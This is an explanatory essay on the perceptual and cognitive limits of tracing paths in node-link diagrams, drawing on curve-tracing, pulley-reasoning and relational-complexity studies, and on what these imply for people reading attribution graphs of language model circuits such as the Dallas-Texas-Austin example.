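# Following Paths Through Node-Link Diagrams, and Through Diagrams of Language Model Circuits

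## Paths in diagrams and paths through a language model

A node-link diagram uses dots or boxes to represent things and lines to represent the relations between them, as in a family tree or an underground map. A direct relation is easy to read because a single line shows it. To trace an indirect relation, the reader has to find a chain of lines that connects the two things, follow it past lines that lead elsewhere, and remember the steps along the way. Since the mid-1990s, experimenters have measured how people do this, what slows them down, and where they go wrong.

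Since 2025, researchers who study the inner workings of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have been drawing node-link diagrams called attribution graphs. The dots represent pieces of a model's internal activity, and a chain of lines from input to output is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. Many of these graphs are enormous. How far do the known limits on tracing paths by eye apply to the people who have to read them?

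### The parts of a graph

The drawing represents a graph, which in mathematics means a set of nodes (the things) and a set of edges (the connections between pairs of them). Suppose an investigator is tracing an infection among seven people, A to G, and puts an edge between any two who have met. The edges are A–B, A–E, B–C, B–E, C–D, D–G, E–F and F–G. The degree of a node is the number of edges that end at it, so B and E have degree three and the other nodes have degree two.

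A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another, and each edge is one hop. The infection could have travelled from A to G through B, C and D, in four hops, or through E and F, in three. No other path is shorter, so A–E–F–G is the shortest path. In the shortest-path task, the standard experiment in this field, people look at a drawing with two marked nodes and try to find the path with the fewest hops. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) surveyed 152 experiments on node-link diagrams. Path finding appeared in 66 of them, more than any other task about how a graph connects.

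Edges can also have a direction and a weight. If the investigator learns that F could have infected E but E could not have infected F, the edge between them becomes an arrow from F to E. That rules out the three-hop route, so the shortest path from A to G is now the one with four hops. A weight is a number attached to an edge, here perhaps the hours that two people spent together. With weights, the shortest path may not be the one to look for, since an infection may be more likely to spread through four long meetings than through three handshakes.

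A graph doesn't determine where its nodes go on the page. Someone can draw these seven people with no lines crossing, or with crossings that don't represent any meeting. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, Purchase drew one graph of 16 nodes and 28 edges in ten ways and asked 55 students the same kinds of questions about it. Errors and answer times varied between drawings, most of all with the number of crossings.

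### Finding, tracing and combining

To read a multi-step connection, a person must find the end nodes, trace the edges between them, and combine the steps into a conclusion. It helps to consider these tasks separately, because what makes one hard may not affect another.

Eye movements give some evidence for the split. Körner (2011), in *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes in comprehension*, showed people hierarchical graphs of the kind found in family trees and computer folders. The tasks required searching for two nodes, reasoning about how they were related, or both. People searched a graph much as they search any cluttered picture, and the graph's properties mostly made no difference. Reasoning usually followed as a separate stage, and intersecting lines did affect it. In a follow-up, *Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in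 Graph Comprehension* (2014), comprehension fell sharply when the experimenters masked the graph once the search was over. When they instead secretly changed the relation between the two nodes at that moment, people mostly answered according to the changed graph. So the readers had not taken in the relation while they were looking for the nodes.

Körner's work is good evidence for treating search as a separate stage, but it doesn't help much in dividing the rest, because Körner's reasoning stage includes both following the lines and deciding what they mean. The rest is worth dividing because people use graphs for different purposes. Purchase distinguishes reading a graph's bare structure, typically to find the length of the shortest path, from interpreting it for a practical purpose, such as working out which parts of a program a change to one component would affect. Both tasks require tracing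 edges, but the programmer must also know what each edge means and whether the effects carry over from one edge to the next. Purchase tested only the reading of bare structure and left interpretation to a later study.

Most path experiments also remove the search. Purchase highlighted the two end nodes in black so that her timings would not include the time spent finding them. Dawson, Munzner and McGrenere (2015), in *A search-set model of path tracing in graphs*, coloured one end red and the other blue and left every other node black. This design is sensible for measuring tracing, but it means the results reflect tracing almost entirely, while a reader facing several hundred labelled boxes has the other two jobs to do as well.

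### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new text one token at a time. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model that anyone can download, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token at each layer. We can picture the computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Some components of a layer move information from earlier columns to later ones, and others rework the information within a column.

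People can read little from a model's raw numbers, so researchers train a second system that re-expresses much of the model's activity as features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, as narrow as a single word or as broad as a mood. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Only a small fraction are active on any given text. Researchers name a feature by looking at passages that activate it, so the name is their interpretation, and sometimes a rough one.

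An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Its edges are directed, always running from an earlier layer to a later one and never back to an earlier token, so no path can loop. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines an edge's weight as the amount that one feature directly adds to or subtracts from another's activity. If a feature affects the output only through other features, its influence appears as a path of several hops. The researchers compute the graph on a simplified stand-in for the model, so they treat a path as a hypothesis to test on the model itself.

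### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might instead have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it. In the simplified drawing, an arrow leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and another leads from there to "say Austin" features, which promote the word "Austin". A separate chain runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and meets the Texas route at "say Austin". Each box is a supernode, a group of features with related meanings that the researchers drew as one node. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and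 colleagues, 2025) describes the same combination in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model, with some paths through Texas and some straight from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the Texas route was real by intervening on the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, as expected from the diagram. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step also appears in other prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions of this type about US states and countries, and their automatic labelling found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the software missed them.

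Researchers call the Dallas prompt a two-hop question because it takes two steps of reasoning, but the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" and "say Austin" to the output has three edges, even in the simplified drawing. The shortcut has fewer. Someone who treated the drawing as a shortest-path task would pick the shortcut and leave out Texas, the step that makes the example interesting.

A single path is also not the whole explanation, because Texas leads to Austin only in combination with the request for a capital. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the example in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and intervened on each supernode in turn. When they intervened on one labelled "capital city first token", the model reached the middle step but went no further, answering "Texas" with a probability of 93%. A reader could trace the line from Dallas to Austin correctly and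 still miss half of the mechanism by ignoring the branch that joins it.

A reader can also find the right node and be wrong about the path. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) decoded the internal numbers of Gemma-3-4B-it into words, layer by layer. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" from about the sixth layer, and replacing it with "California" at that token, at layer 21, changed the answer to "Sacramento". "Texas" was also readable at the final token, just before the answer. But on a larger set of such questions, Zahedi and colleagues found that the model did not use the state or country at that position. A reader therefore cannot tell from a label alone whether a concept present at some position is a step on the way to the output.

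### Small graphs in the laboratory, large ones in practice

The drawing with a handful of boxes takes a lot of human work to make. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, started from a graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B that had 1,182 features even after pruning, which removes nodes and edges with little estimated influence. A public, hand-annotated version groups 21 features into five named supernodes. The simple explanation involving Texas holds up in experimental tests, but by Birardi and Paulo's measure, only 30% of the influence from input to output passes through those 21 features. Their own software grouped 458 features into eight supernodes and raised the figure to 53%.

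A graph's size depends heavily on how much the researcher prunes it. Patel and colleagues got the Dallas graph down to 42 features with a stricter threshold and a different set of features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph typically still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret at once. Some of what remains hardly affects the answer, such as the many weak supernodes about other states and their capitals that Arora and colleagues found in the complete Llama graph.

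Most of the perceptual experiments used much smaller graphs. Of the 152 experiments in the survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, 121 used graphs of 100 nodes or fewer, and 113 used graphs of 200 edges or fewer. Only 33 used directed graphs. To find where people fail, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, asked 22 people with a background in computer science for the length of the shortest path in graphs of 25 to 175 nodes. With six edges per node, participants failed on more than half of the trials once the graph had 50 nodes. With two edges per node, they failed that often only above 100 nodes. The experimenters went no higher than six edges per node because denser graphs had been unreadable in pilot tests. A graph with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges has more than ten edges per node.

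Dawson and colleagues' experiment does not show that nobody can read an attribution graph. Its participants had a static picture and at most 90 seconds for each search. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, built an interactive interface for picking out key paths and returning to them later, and Patel and colleagues report that a researcher may spend one to two hours annotating a single attribution graph.

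Labels are the hardest difference to assess. The nodes in the path experiments were mostly plain dots, while the nodes of an attribution graph carry words. Words might help, since a reader who suspects that Texas is involved can look for it. They might equally mislead, if a plausible series of labels persuades the reader that a path exists before anyone has checked the edges. Experiments with plain dots cannot settle this, and applying any of their results to circuit reading is an inference until someone tests it on circuit readers. The inference is probably safest for results about the limits of eyesight, because even a researcher who knows which arrow matters may still have to follow it through many others to see where it ends.

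## How the eye follows a single line: experiments since the 1980s

The simplest path-tracing task has no nodes or branches. The viewer sees some lines and decides whether two points lie on the same one. Experiments since the 1980s indicate that people do this piece by piece along the line, which takes measurable time, though they usually feel that they see the answer at once.

### Visual routines

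In "Visual routines" (1984), the vision researcher Shimon Ullman proposed that people judge spatial relations by running short sequences of basic operations. These might include shifting the focus of processing, marking a place, tracing a boundary, and spreading activity outwards until it meets a boundary. A fixed set of operations, combined in different orders, could support an unlimited number of judgements.

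Ullman's main reason was the variety of shapes. The visual system could have a dedicated detector for an edge or a corner, but it could hardly store a template for every curve that might join two points. A procedure works even on curves that nobody has seen before. Ullman (1996), in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines*, considers two procedures for deciding whether an X lies inside a closed curve. The first draws a ray from the X to the edge of the picture and counts how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means that the X is inside. This method fails when the picture contains other curves, which don't trouble people. The second "colours" outwards from the X without crossing any boundary, then checks whether the colour has reached a point known to be outside. Colouring works in more cases, but in its basic form it takes longer on bigger figures, whereas people are hardly any slower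 on them. Ullman did not claim to know which procedure the brain uses.

The proposal is easier to test for lines. If people decide by tracing, they should answer more slowly when the stretch of line between the two points is longer, even if the points are no further apart.

### Timing the trace

Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay ran that test in 1986. *Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991) describes the design. Each display had two winding curves that never crossed, and two Xs. One X always appeared on the central curve, where the participant was already looking. The other was either on the same curve, at one of four distances along it, or on the other curve. Participants had to answer "same" or "different" as fast as they could without making many mistakes. The straight-line gap between the Xs was always 1.8 degrees of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of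 a little finger at arm's length). Only the length of curve between them varied, so anyone judging by straight-line distance would have been equally fast at all four distances along the curve.

The time to answer "same" rose steadily with the length of curve between the two points. According to *Cognitive programs*, a later paper that models the task, that length ranged from 2.2 to 8.8 degrees, and the average tracing speed was about 40 degrees per second. At that speed, the longest stretch takes about a sixth of a second more than the shortest, a difference too small for a person to notice but easy for a computer to measure. "Different" answers were generally slower still. Their times can't be plotted against curve length, because the two points lie on separate curves.

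Participants traced the line at the same speed whether the display vanished after a quarter of a second, which made eye movements of little use, or stayed for up to two and a half seconds. Some process inside the visual system therefore moves along the line, and it can work from a single glance, without the eyes following the line.

Pringle and Egeth reported a similar delay in 1988. Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011) note in *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision* that the lines in that study were short and the delays were tens of milliseconds. Pringle and Egeth's results, like some of Jolicoeur's, also suggested that tracing is slower on more tightly curved lines. These effects are small and were measured with very clean pictures, but the basic pattern has held up well across laboratories.

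### Why a nearby line slows the trace

Jolicoeur and Ingleton showed 32 students the same pairs of curves at two sizes, one twice the other. Size made little or no difference to the answer times, and neither did knowing in advance which size was coming. At a fixed tracing speed, each stretch of line would have added twice as much time at the larger size, so the students must have traced the large curves about twice as fast, measured in degrees of visual angle per second.

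Doubling the size of a picture also doubles the gaps between its lines and makes the bends gentler. Jolicoeur and colleagues had already found evidence that the gaps matter. They filled a display with evenly spaced parallel lines and asked people whether two dots were on the same line. People took longer to answer when the dots were further apart, and distance slowed them more when the lines were closer together. Jolicoeur and colleagues proposed that people trace with a kind of window that must contain only one line at a time. The window can be wide and advance in long steps through open space, but it has to shrink and advance more slowly near another line, because a long step might land on the wrong one.

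These findings imply that magnifying a whole diagram should do little for tracing speed, because it stretches the lines and the gaps equally. Moving the lines apart should help more, though none of the experiments tested this on a diagram. Magnification would still help where lines are too close for the eye to separate, but that is a problem of acuity and visual crowding and has little to do with tracing.

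When people trace a single line with no crossings and no choices to make, clutter mostly slows them down and has little effect on their accuracy. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people listed the coloured dots along a spiral in order, and their accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6% as the turns moved closer together. Many vision-language models failed the same test.

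### Attention spreading along a curve

Roelfsema and Houtkamp propose that attention travels along the line, spreading from neuron to neuron. In their account, when two curves appear, they activate many neurons in the early visual areas, each responding to a short piece of line within its receptive field, a small patch of the scene. This initial response does not mark which pieces belong together.

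Neurons that represent adjoining pieces of a curve are connected. In the proposed mechanism, a connection can pass on extra activity only if the neurons at both ends are already responding to something. An unbroken curve therefore has an unbroken chain of usable connections from the moment it appears, while an empty gap between two curves has none. Other brain areas cannot detect this chain directly. To find out where it leads, the brain has to boost the activity at one point, say from 40 to 60 spikes per second, and let the boost spread along the chain. The boost takes longer to travel along a longer chain, and once it reaches the far end, other areas can use it to give an answer or move the eyes.

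Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse had looked for such a boost in monkeys in 1998. The monkeys stared at a fixation point while two curves appeared, one of them attached to the point. They then had to look at the circle at the far end of the attached curve. The experimenters recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Neurons there began responding about 40 milliseconds after the curves appeared, at first equally to both. The response to the attached curve became stronger only after about 140 milliseconds, and this increase came later for neurons whose receptive fields lay further along the curve. A later analysis estimated an average delay of 50 milliseconds from one receptive field to the next non-overlapping one.

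In 2003 Houtkamp, Spekreijse and Roelfsema had participants trace a curve to its end while colours appeared briefly on different segments, and asked them to report one of the colours. Early in a trial, participants did best with colours near the start of the curve. Later they could report colours along the whole of it. This also favours the idea that attention spreads along the curve. *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?* describes an older idea, in which attention slides along the line like a zoom lens, but such a lens would have left the start of the curve later in the trial. Researchers were still testing the two accounts against each other in 2008. Under both, longer lines take longer to trace, so the timing results alone cannot decide between them.

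The recordings from monkeys are good evidence about when the boost arrives at each place, but weaker evidence about what causes it. As Roelfsema and Houtkamp acknowledge, the boost in the primary visual cortex could come from feedback by other areas, including the frontal area that plans eye movements. In their data, the boost appeared at only 56 of 96 recording sites. They suggest that some neurons carry the boost while others keep an undisturbed record of the picture.

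The spreading account can also explain the effect of nearby lines. Neurons in higher visual areas have larger receptive fields, so a boost that spreads among them travels farther with each step, but a large receptive field is useless if a second curve also falls inside it. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Pooresmaeili and colleagues showed monkeys curves with a bottleneck, where the two lines came close together. Narrowing the gap delayed the boost only for the part of the curve beyond the bottleneck. If clutter made the whole task harder, the boost should have been delayed before the bottleneck too.

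Mollard and colleagues then built an artificial neural network with receptive fields of four sizes and trained it by rewarding correct answers. After training on short curves, it could also trace longer ones, and its behaviour matched the human and monkey timings. This shows that the mechanism can trace curves, but it is weaker evidence about the slowing itself, because they had trained the scale-selecting part of the network to respond only where a receptive field contained a single, straight, connected piece of line.

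### Smooth lines that stand out, and zigzags that don't

Some lines seem to stand out from a picture without any tracing. In 1993 Field, Hayes and Hess showed people a display of small striped patches, most of them pointing in random directions, with a few aligned end to end along a gently curving path. The path stood out even though no single patch in it differed from the background. Decades earlier, Gestalt psychologists had described the tendency to see pieces of line that continue one another smoothly as one thing, which they called good continuation. Finding such paths in a scattered display is called contour integration.

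Roelfsema and Houtkamp argue that good continuation works instantly here but takes time in curve tracing because the two tasks require different judgments. Against a random background, viewers only need to detect that some patches are well aligned with their neighbours, and neurons sensitive to alignment can do that everywhere at once. When the display contains a second smooth string and viewers must decide whether two patches belong to the same string, detecting alignment is not enough, because both strings are equally well aligned. In a 2010 test of this second task, answer times rose linearly with the number of patches between the two, just as they had for continuous curves.

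Neighbouring pieces of a zigzag point in different directions, so the neurons that detect alignment respond little at the corners, and the zigzag doesn't stand out as a unit among other lines. Its pieces still touch, and a person can follow them from one to the next. On the spreading account, this should be slow, because a large receptive field that takes in a corner no longer contains a straight piece of line, and the boost has to pass through smaller fields. That would fit the finding that people trace tightly curved lines more slowly, though applying that finding to sharp corners is an extrapolation.

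The same is true of colour. People see a single red string among strings of other colours at once, but if there are two red strings, they have to trace them to tell which is which. Highlighting one path in a diagram relies on that path having a unique colour, so highlighting several paths in the same colour loses much of the benefit.

### From curves to graphs

Some of these findings should apply fairly directly to node-link diagrams, because an edge is a line and a reader has to follow it to find where it ends. Long edges should take more time to follow than short ones, and edges with close neighbours more than isolated ones. The distinction between seeing that lines are there and knowing what they connect also fits Körner's split between search and reasoning.

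Following a path through a graph is different, because all the edges of a connected graph form one figure. In the infection example, A, G and everyone else are on the same connected drawing, so knowing that two points are joined doesn't tell the reader which route joins them. A boost that spread along every touching line would fill the whole drawing without picking out a route. The spreading account doesn't explain how a person who arrives at E from A decides to go on to F and not to B. Readers of an attribution graph have to make that kind of decision repeatedly.

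Good continuation, the tendency to follow a line straight on, is an unreliable guide in node-link diagrams. It keeps the reader on the right line where two edges merely cross. At a node, however, the edge that continues straight may not belong to the path, and the correct edge may turn sharply. Later experiments on graphs measured the effect of such turns. A node also interrupts the line with a dot or a box of text to read. The curves used in the 1986 work had no crossings, junctions or labels.

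Practice might close some of the gap. In an experiment by Vecera and Farah, people were faster to judge whether two dots were on the same letter when the letters were upright than when they were upside down. Roelfsema and Houtkamp cite this result and argue that long experience lets the brain recognise a familiar shape without tracing it. A commuter may recognise routes on an underground map in a similar way. But a circuit reader gets a new graph for every prompt, and so can grow familiar with the general layout but not with the routes.

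At 40 degrees per second, a person could trace an uncluttered line across a wide monitor in under two seconds, while Dawson and colleagues allowed 90 seconds for a search. Crowded lines slow the trace, but probably not by enough to fill that time. People must spend much of the rest choosing edges, abandoning wrong ones and remembering which have already failed.

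## Holding several steps in mind: studies of reasoning since 1992

A reader can trace every line of a path correctly and still misunderstand it. In a row of five interlocking gears, it is easy to see that the first connects to the fifth through the three between them. But to say which way the fifth gear turns when the first turns clockwise, the viewer has to work out each gear's direction in turn, keeping the result in mind for the next step. Paths in an attribution graph also require this, because an edge can add to the next feature's activity or subtract from it. If A suppresses B and B suppresses C, then more of A means more of C, other things being equal, but a reader who only followed the lines would know just that A affects C, not in which direction.

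Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning with pulleys, sums and bar charts. Their results apply to attribution graphs only by inference, but they suggest that long chains and steps with many inputs are hard for different reasons.

### Pulleys, one at a time

In 1992 the psychologist Mary Hegarty published experiments on mental animation, her term for working out from a still diagram how a machine would move. Participants saw a drawing of a pulley system and a sentence about how it moves, for example that one pulley turns counterclockwise when somebody pulls the rope. They had to decide whether the sentence was true.

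Hegarty (2004), in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, reports that people inferring how a pulley in a pulley system moves took longer the further it was from the pulled end of the rope. They should have needed about the same time for every pulley if they had pictured all the parts moving at once, as they do in a real system, and then inspected the pulley in question. They looked at that pulley and at parts earlier in the chain of causes, but not at later parts. Hegarty concluded that people start from the pulled rope and infer the motion of one part at a time, each from the part it touches.

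Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, repeated the task with 33 students and added control sentences that described only how the parts were attached, such as whether a pulley hung from the ceiling. For one pulley system, students took about five seconds to check these, wherever the part was in the chain. Sentences about motion took them 7.1 seconds for parts at the beginning of the chain, 8.7 in the middle and 11.1 at the end. The extra time therefore came from working out the motion, not from reading the sentence or finding the part.

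Hegarty and Sims found that errors also rose along the chain, but only for students with low scores on a paper-folding test, which measures how well someone can imagine a series of changes to a shape. On the same pulley system, low scorers were wrong about motion 2% of the time at the beginning of the chain, 8% in the middle and 42% at the end, where guessing would have given 50%. High scorers made errors on fewer than 3% of all trials. The two groups took about equally long, which suggests that they used the same method with different success. Because the study left out students with middling scores, the gap is wider than it would be between two students picked at random.

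In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty explored why the end of the chain is so much harder when each step resembles the last. She used a computer model that worked through a simple two-pulley system, keeping each part it had dealt with in a small memory while it worked on the next. The model stalled before the second pulley when it had room for three items, much like a low scorer, but reached the end when it had room for four. It also reached the end with room for three once Hegarty added rules that cleared out parts it no longer needed. The same errors can therefore come from having too little memory or from managing it badly.

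If limited memory causes errors, making notes should help. In a 1997 experiment, Hegarty and Steinhoff let some participants make notes on the diagrams, such as an arrow on each part whose direction they had worked out. Only about half did. Low scorers who made notes made fewer errors than those who did not, but people who choose to take notes may also be more careful in other ways.

Another experiment, by Sims and Hegarty, suggests that the pulley task relies more on visual than on verbal memory, because holding a visual pattern in mind interfered with the task more than holding words did. Someone searching a node-link diagram has to remember both where they have been and what each step implies, and both probably draw on visual memory. That might be one reason people go back over the same path.

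People sometimes use a rule instead of reasoning step by step. Schwartz and Black found that people given gear problems began by imagining each gear turning, then noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions and applied that rule. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, likewise describes mechanical reasoning as a mixture of mental simulation and rules of thumb. A similar rule applies to a single path in an attribution graph: the first feature raises the last if the number of suppressing edges is even, and lowers it if the number is odd. A reader who knows this can count the edges instead of imagining each effect in turn. The rule doesn't give the size of the effect, or the combined effect when several paths reach the same feature.

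### Relational complexity

Hegarty notes that some machines can't be animated piece by piece, because the motion of one part depends on several others at once. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, proposed a general measure for such cases. The measure, relational complexity, is the number of interacting items that a person must consider together in a single step. They argued that this number limits human reasoning much more than the total number of items or steps does. For example, counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy.

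They classified relations by the number of terms:

- A unary relation has one term, as in "the dog is big".
- A binary relation has two, as in "a whale is bigger than a dolphin".
- A ternary relation has three, as in 2 + 3 = 5, where any two of the numbers determine the other.
- A quaternary relation has four, as in the proportion 1/2 = 3/6, where changing any one number makes the statement false unless another changes to match.

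Halford and colleagues put the adult limit at about one quaternary relation at a time. They called it a soft limit because estimates vary between studies and people. The figure came mostly from memory research, in which several studies had found that people can handle about four separate units of information at once. To apply it to reasoning, they had to assume that one term of a relation uses as much capacity as one unit in memory. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, that they could interpret with confidence. Ten people said two factors, 14 said three and six said four. Three factors and the outcome they affect make four terms, which fits the theory, but people's opinions of their own ability are weak evidence.

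### Chunking and segmentation

People understand things with more than four parts. Halford and colleagues attribute this to two ways of reducing the load, both of which have drawbacks.

Chunking means treating several items as one. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation with three terms, but a driver can read "60 km/h" off a dial as a single quantity, which leaves room to think about speed together with other things. To work out what happens to the speed if the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to break the chunk back into its terms. A supernode in an attribution graph is a chunk in this sense, and it hides the relations among the features inside it.

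Segmentation means dividing a task into steps and doing them in order. To check whether 4/8 equals 12/24, a person can convert the first fraction to 0.5, then the second to 0.5, and compare the results. Because no step involves all four numbers, the person gets the right answer without having the whole proportion in mind, and so may not understand why the method works.

People also have to work out the steps, which can be harder than carrying them out. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the effort goes into finding an order in which to do it, because the parts of the sentence make little sense on their own.

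### A chain of links and a joint condition

Some relations lose information when they are split into smaller ones. Halford and colleagues' test is to split the relation, rejoin the parts, and see whether the original returns. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. A list of who played what and a list of what was played where are enough to reconstruct all three facts. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, rejoining the lists produces the false fact that John did too, so person, game and place have to be kept together.

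The same test separates two patterns that can look equally simple in a node-link diagram. One is a chain from A to B to C to D in which each node is active exactly when the one before it is. The links A–B, B–C and C–D together describe the chain's complete behaviour, so a reader can take them one at a time and needs to remember only the state of the latest node. To conclude that A affects C, the reader has to combine two links, which Halford and colleagues count as a ternary step, but a longer chain only adds more steps of the same kind.

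Now suppose that A, B and C all point directly at D, and that D is active when all three are, and only then. Looking at A and D alone, the reader learns that D is never active without A, and that when A is active, D sometimes is and sometimes isn't. The same goes for B and for C. From these facts the reader can tell that D needs all three inputs, but not that the three together are enough to activate it. The rule has four terms, three inputs and an output, and the reader can't recover it by reading the edges separately.

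A person who already knows the rule can check the inputs one at a time, so the mental load falls mainly on people who have to discover it. Readers of attribution graphs are in that position, because the edge weights describe a single prompt and don't show whether two of the three inputs would have been enough. The Dallas example is easier because only two routes meet at "say Austin". With the output, that makes three terms, which most people should be able to handle if they notice both routes.

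The theory doesn't explain the pulley errors by itself. Each pulley requires much the same kind of step, so complexity stays low along the whole chain, yet low scorers failed near the end. Halford and colleagues treat storing a result for later as partly separate from reasoning with it, and cite evidence that storage need not interfere with reasoning. In Hegarty's model, the two compete for the same space. Whichever is right, a reader can fail on a long chain because they forget an earlier result, or on a short one because they can't combine the inputs to a single node.

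### How many variables can people handle?

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the limit directly. They showed bar charts of invented data on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting this sort of data. Participants had to choose the wording that correctly described each chart.

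A chart about cakes, one of the topics, might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. The interaction would be three-way if the difference between the flavours also depended on whether the cakes had icing. Each factor changes the effect of the others, so nobody can interpret them one by one, and the task allows little segmentation.

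More complex charts usually have more bars and more words, and that alone could make them harder. Halford, Baker and colleagues therefore compared problems of similar size, such as one three-way interaction and a pair of two-way interactions that used the same eight bars.

Participants were significantly less accurate, and slower, on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. The 1998 theory also counts the outcome as a term, so a four-way interaction would have five. Whether or not the outcome is counted, the node with three inputs falls at or just below the point where performance began to drop.

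The participants were experts in reading such charts, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation. The form of the chart may matter. Ali and Peebles (2012), in *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension*, found that undergraduates misread even two-way interactions more often in line graphs than in bar graphs. The 2005 experiment used only bar graphs, and participants might have failed at a different point with a better or worse drawing. Nobody has established where that point lies for node-link diagrams.

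According to Halford and colleagues, people often fall back on a simpler version of a problem when the full one is too complex for them. For example, a scientist might run an experiment with three factors but analyse them only two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be correct, but the one that depends on all three factors will be missing. *How much information too much information* (University of Queensland, 2005) warned that overloaded workers may make wrong decisions in this way, especially under time pressure. It also reported that participants' confidence fell along with their performance, which suggests that people can sense when a problem is too complex for them.

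### Objections to a limit of four

Several psychologists criticised the 1998 theory when it appeared. Juan Pascual-Leone argued that chunking and segmentation were loopholes, because whenever somebody succeeds at a task that ought to be too complex, a defender of the theory can say that they must have chunked it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* that the split-and-rejoin test is objective, and that they had used the theory to predict which versions of several tasks would be hard before anyone had observed the difficulty. They conceded that an analyst first needs a well-supported account of how people do the task. This seriously limits the theory's use for circuit reading, where no such account exists.

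Pascual-Leone also counted the terms differently. He held that a proportion has six, the four numbers and the two ratios. The reply was that the ratios count only if the person computes them, in which case the task becomes two ternary steps. So the same problem can differ in complexity from person to person, and even for the same person on different days. A fixed limit on how much a person can hold in mind therefore doesn't tell us how complex a diagram can be.

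Chalmers and McGonigle objected that people often solve apparently complex problems by simple steps. They took the theory to imply, absurdly, that arranging eight items in order requires a relation with eight terms. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied that only the hardest single step counts. Someone who knows that A is larger than both B and C can't yet tell whether B goes before or after C. Learning that B is larger than C settles the order. No decision involves more than three items, however long the list. This answer is convincing, and it gives reason to expect that a long chain in a diagram need not overload anybody at any one step.

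Other commentators thought the theory gave too little weight to knowledge. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied that knowledge and capacity interact, so it makes no sense to ask which matters more. Expertise gives people chunks and ready-made procedures, which reduce the number of items left to combine. An experienced circuit reader may recognise a common arrangement of features and take it in as one item, while a beginner may face more items than they can combine at once.

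The critics' best points are therefore about how to apply the number to a particular task. The replies do not seriously weaken the basic claim that when several things jointly determine an outcome, considering them in pairs is not enough, and people can consider only a few of them together.

### Effort during a path search

Finding a path puts a load on memory even when the edges have no meaning. Yoghourdjian and colleagues also looked for physical signs of this load in their shortest-path experiment, which used 42 graphs of up to 175 nodes. Participants wore a heart-rate monitor and a cap with 32 electrodes to record brain activity, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. Five seconds of blank screen before each graph provided a baseline.

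The experimenters combined accuracy, answer time and participants' own ratings into one score for how hard each graph was. As this score increased, pupil size and activity at seven of the nine electrodes they examined rose at first, then fell on the hardest graphs. The experimenters had expected the signs of effort to keep rising. Heart-rate variability rose overall, perhaps because stress also affects it.

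Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people gave up when the task became too hard, and the participants' answers offer some support for this. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, participants were right about 17% of the time, no better than picking an answer at random. At that density, they also spent no longer on larger graphs than on smaller ones, apparently because many quickly chose "unsure".

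Giving up doesn't fully explain why the signs of effort fell on the hardest graphs, because they still fell when the experimenters excluded the "unsure" trials. On trials that ended in a definite answer, people spent longer on larger graphs. They may have kept looking with less concentration, or settled for the best path they had found. The brain recordings can't distinguish these possibilities, because the experimenters analysed only the last five seconds before each answer. The pupil data are also hard to interpret, because denser graphs make the screen darker, which widens the pupils. That could explain part of the rise in pupil size but not the later fall.

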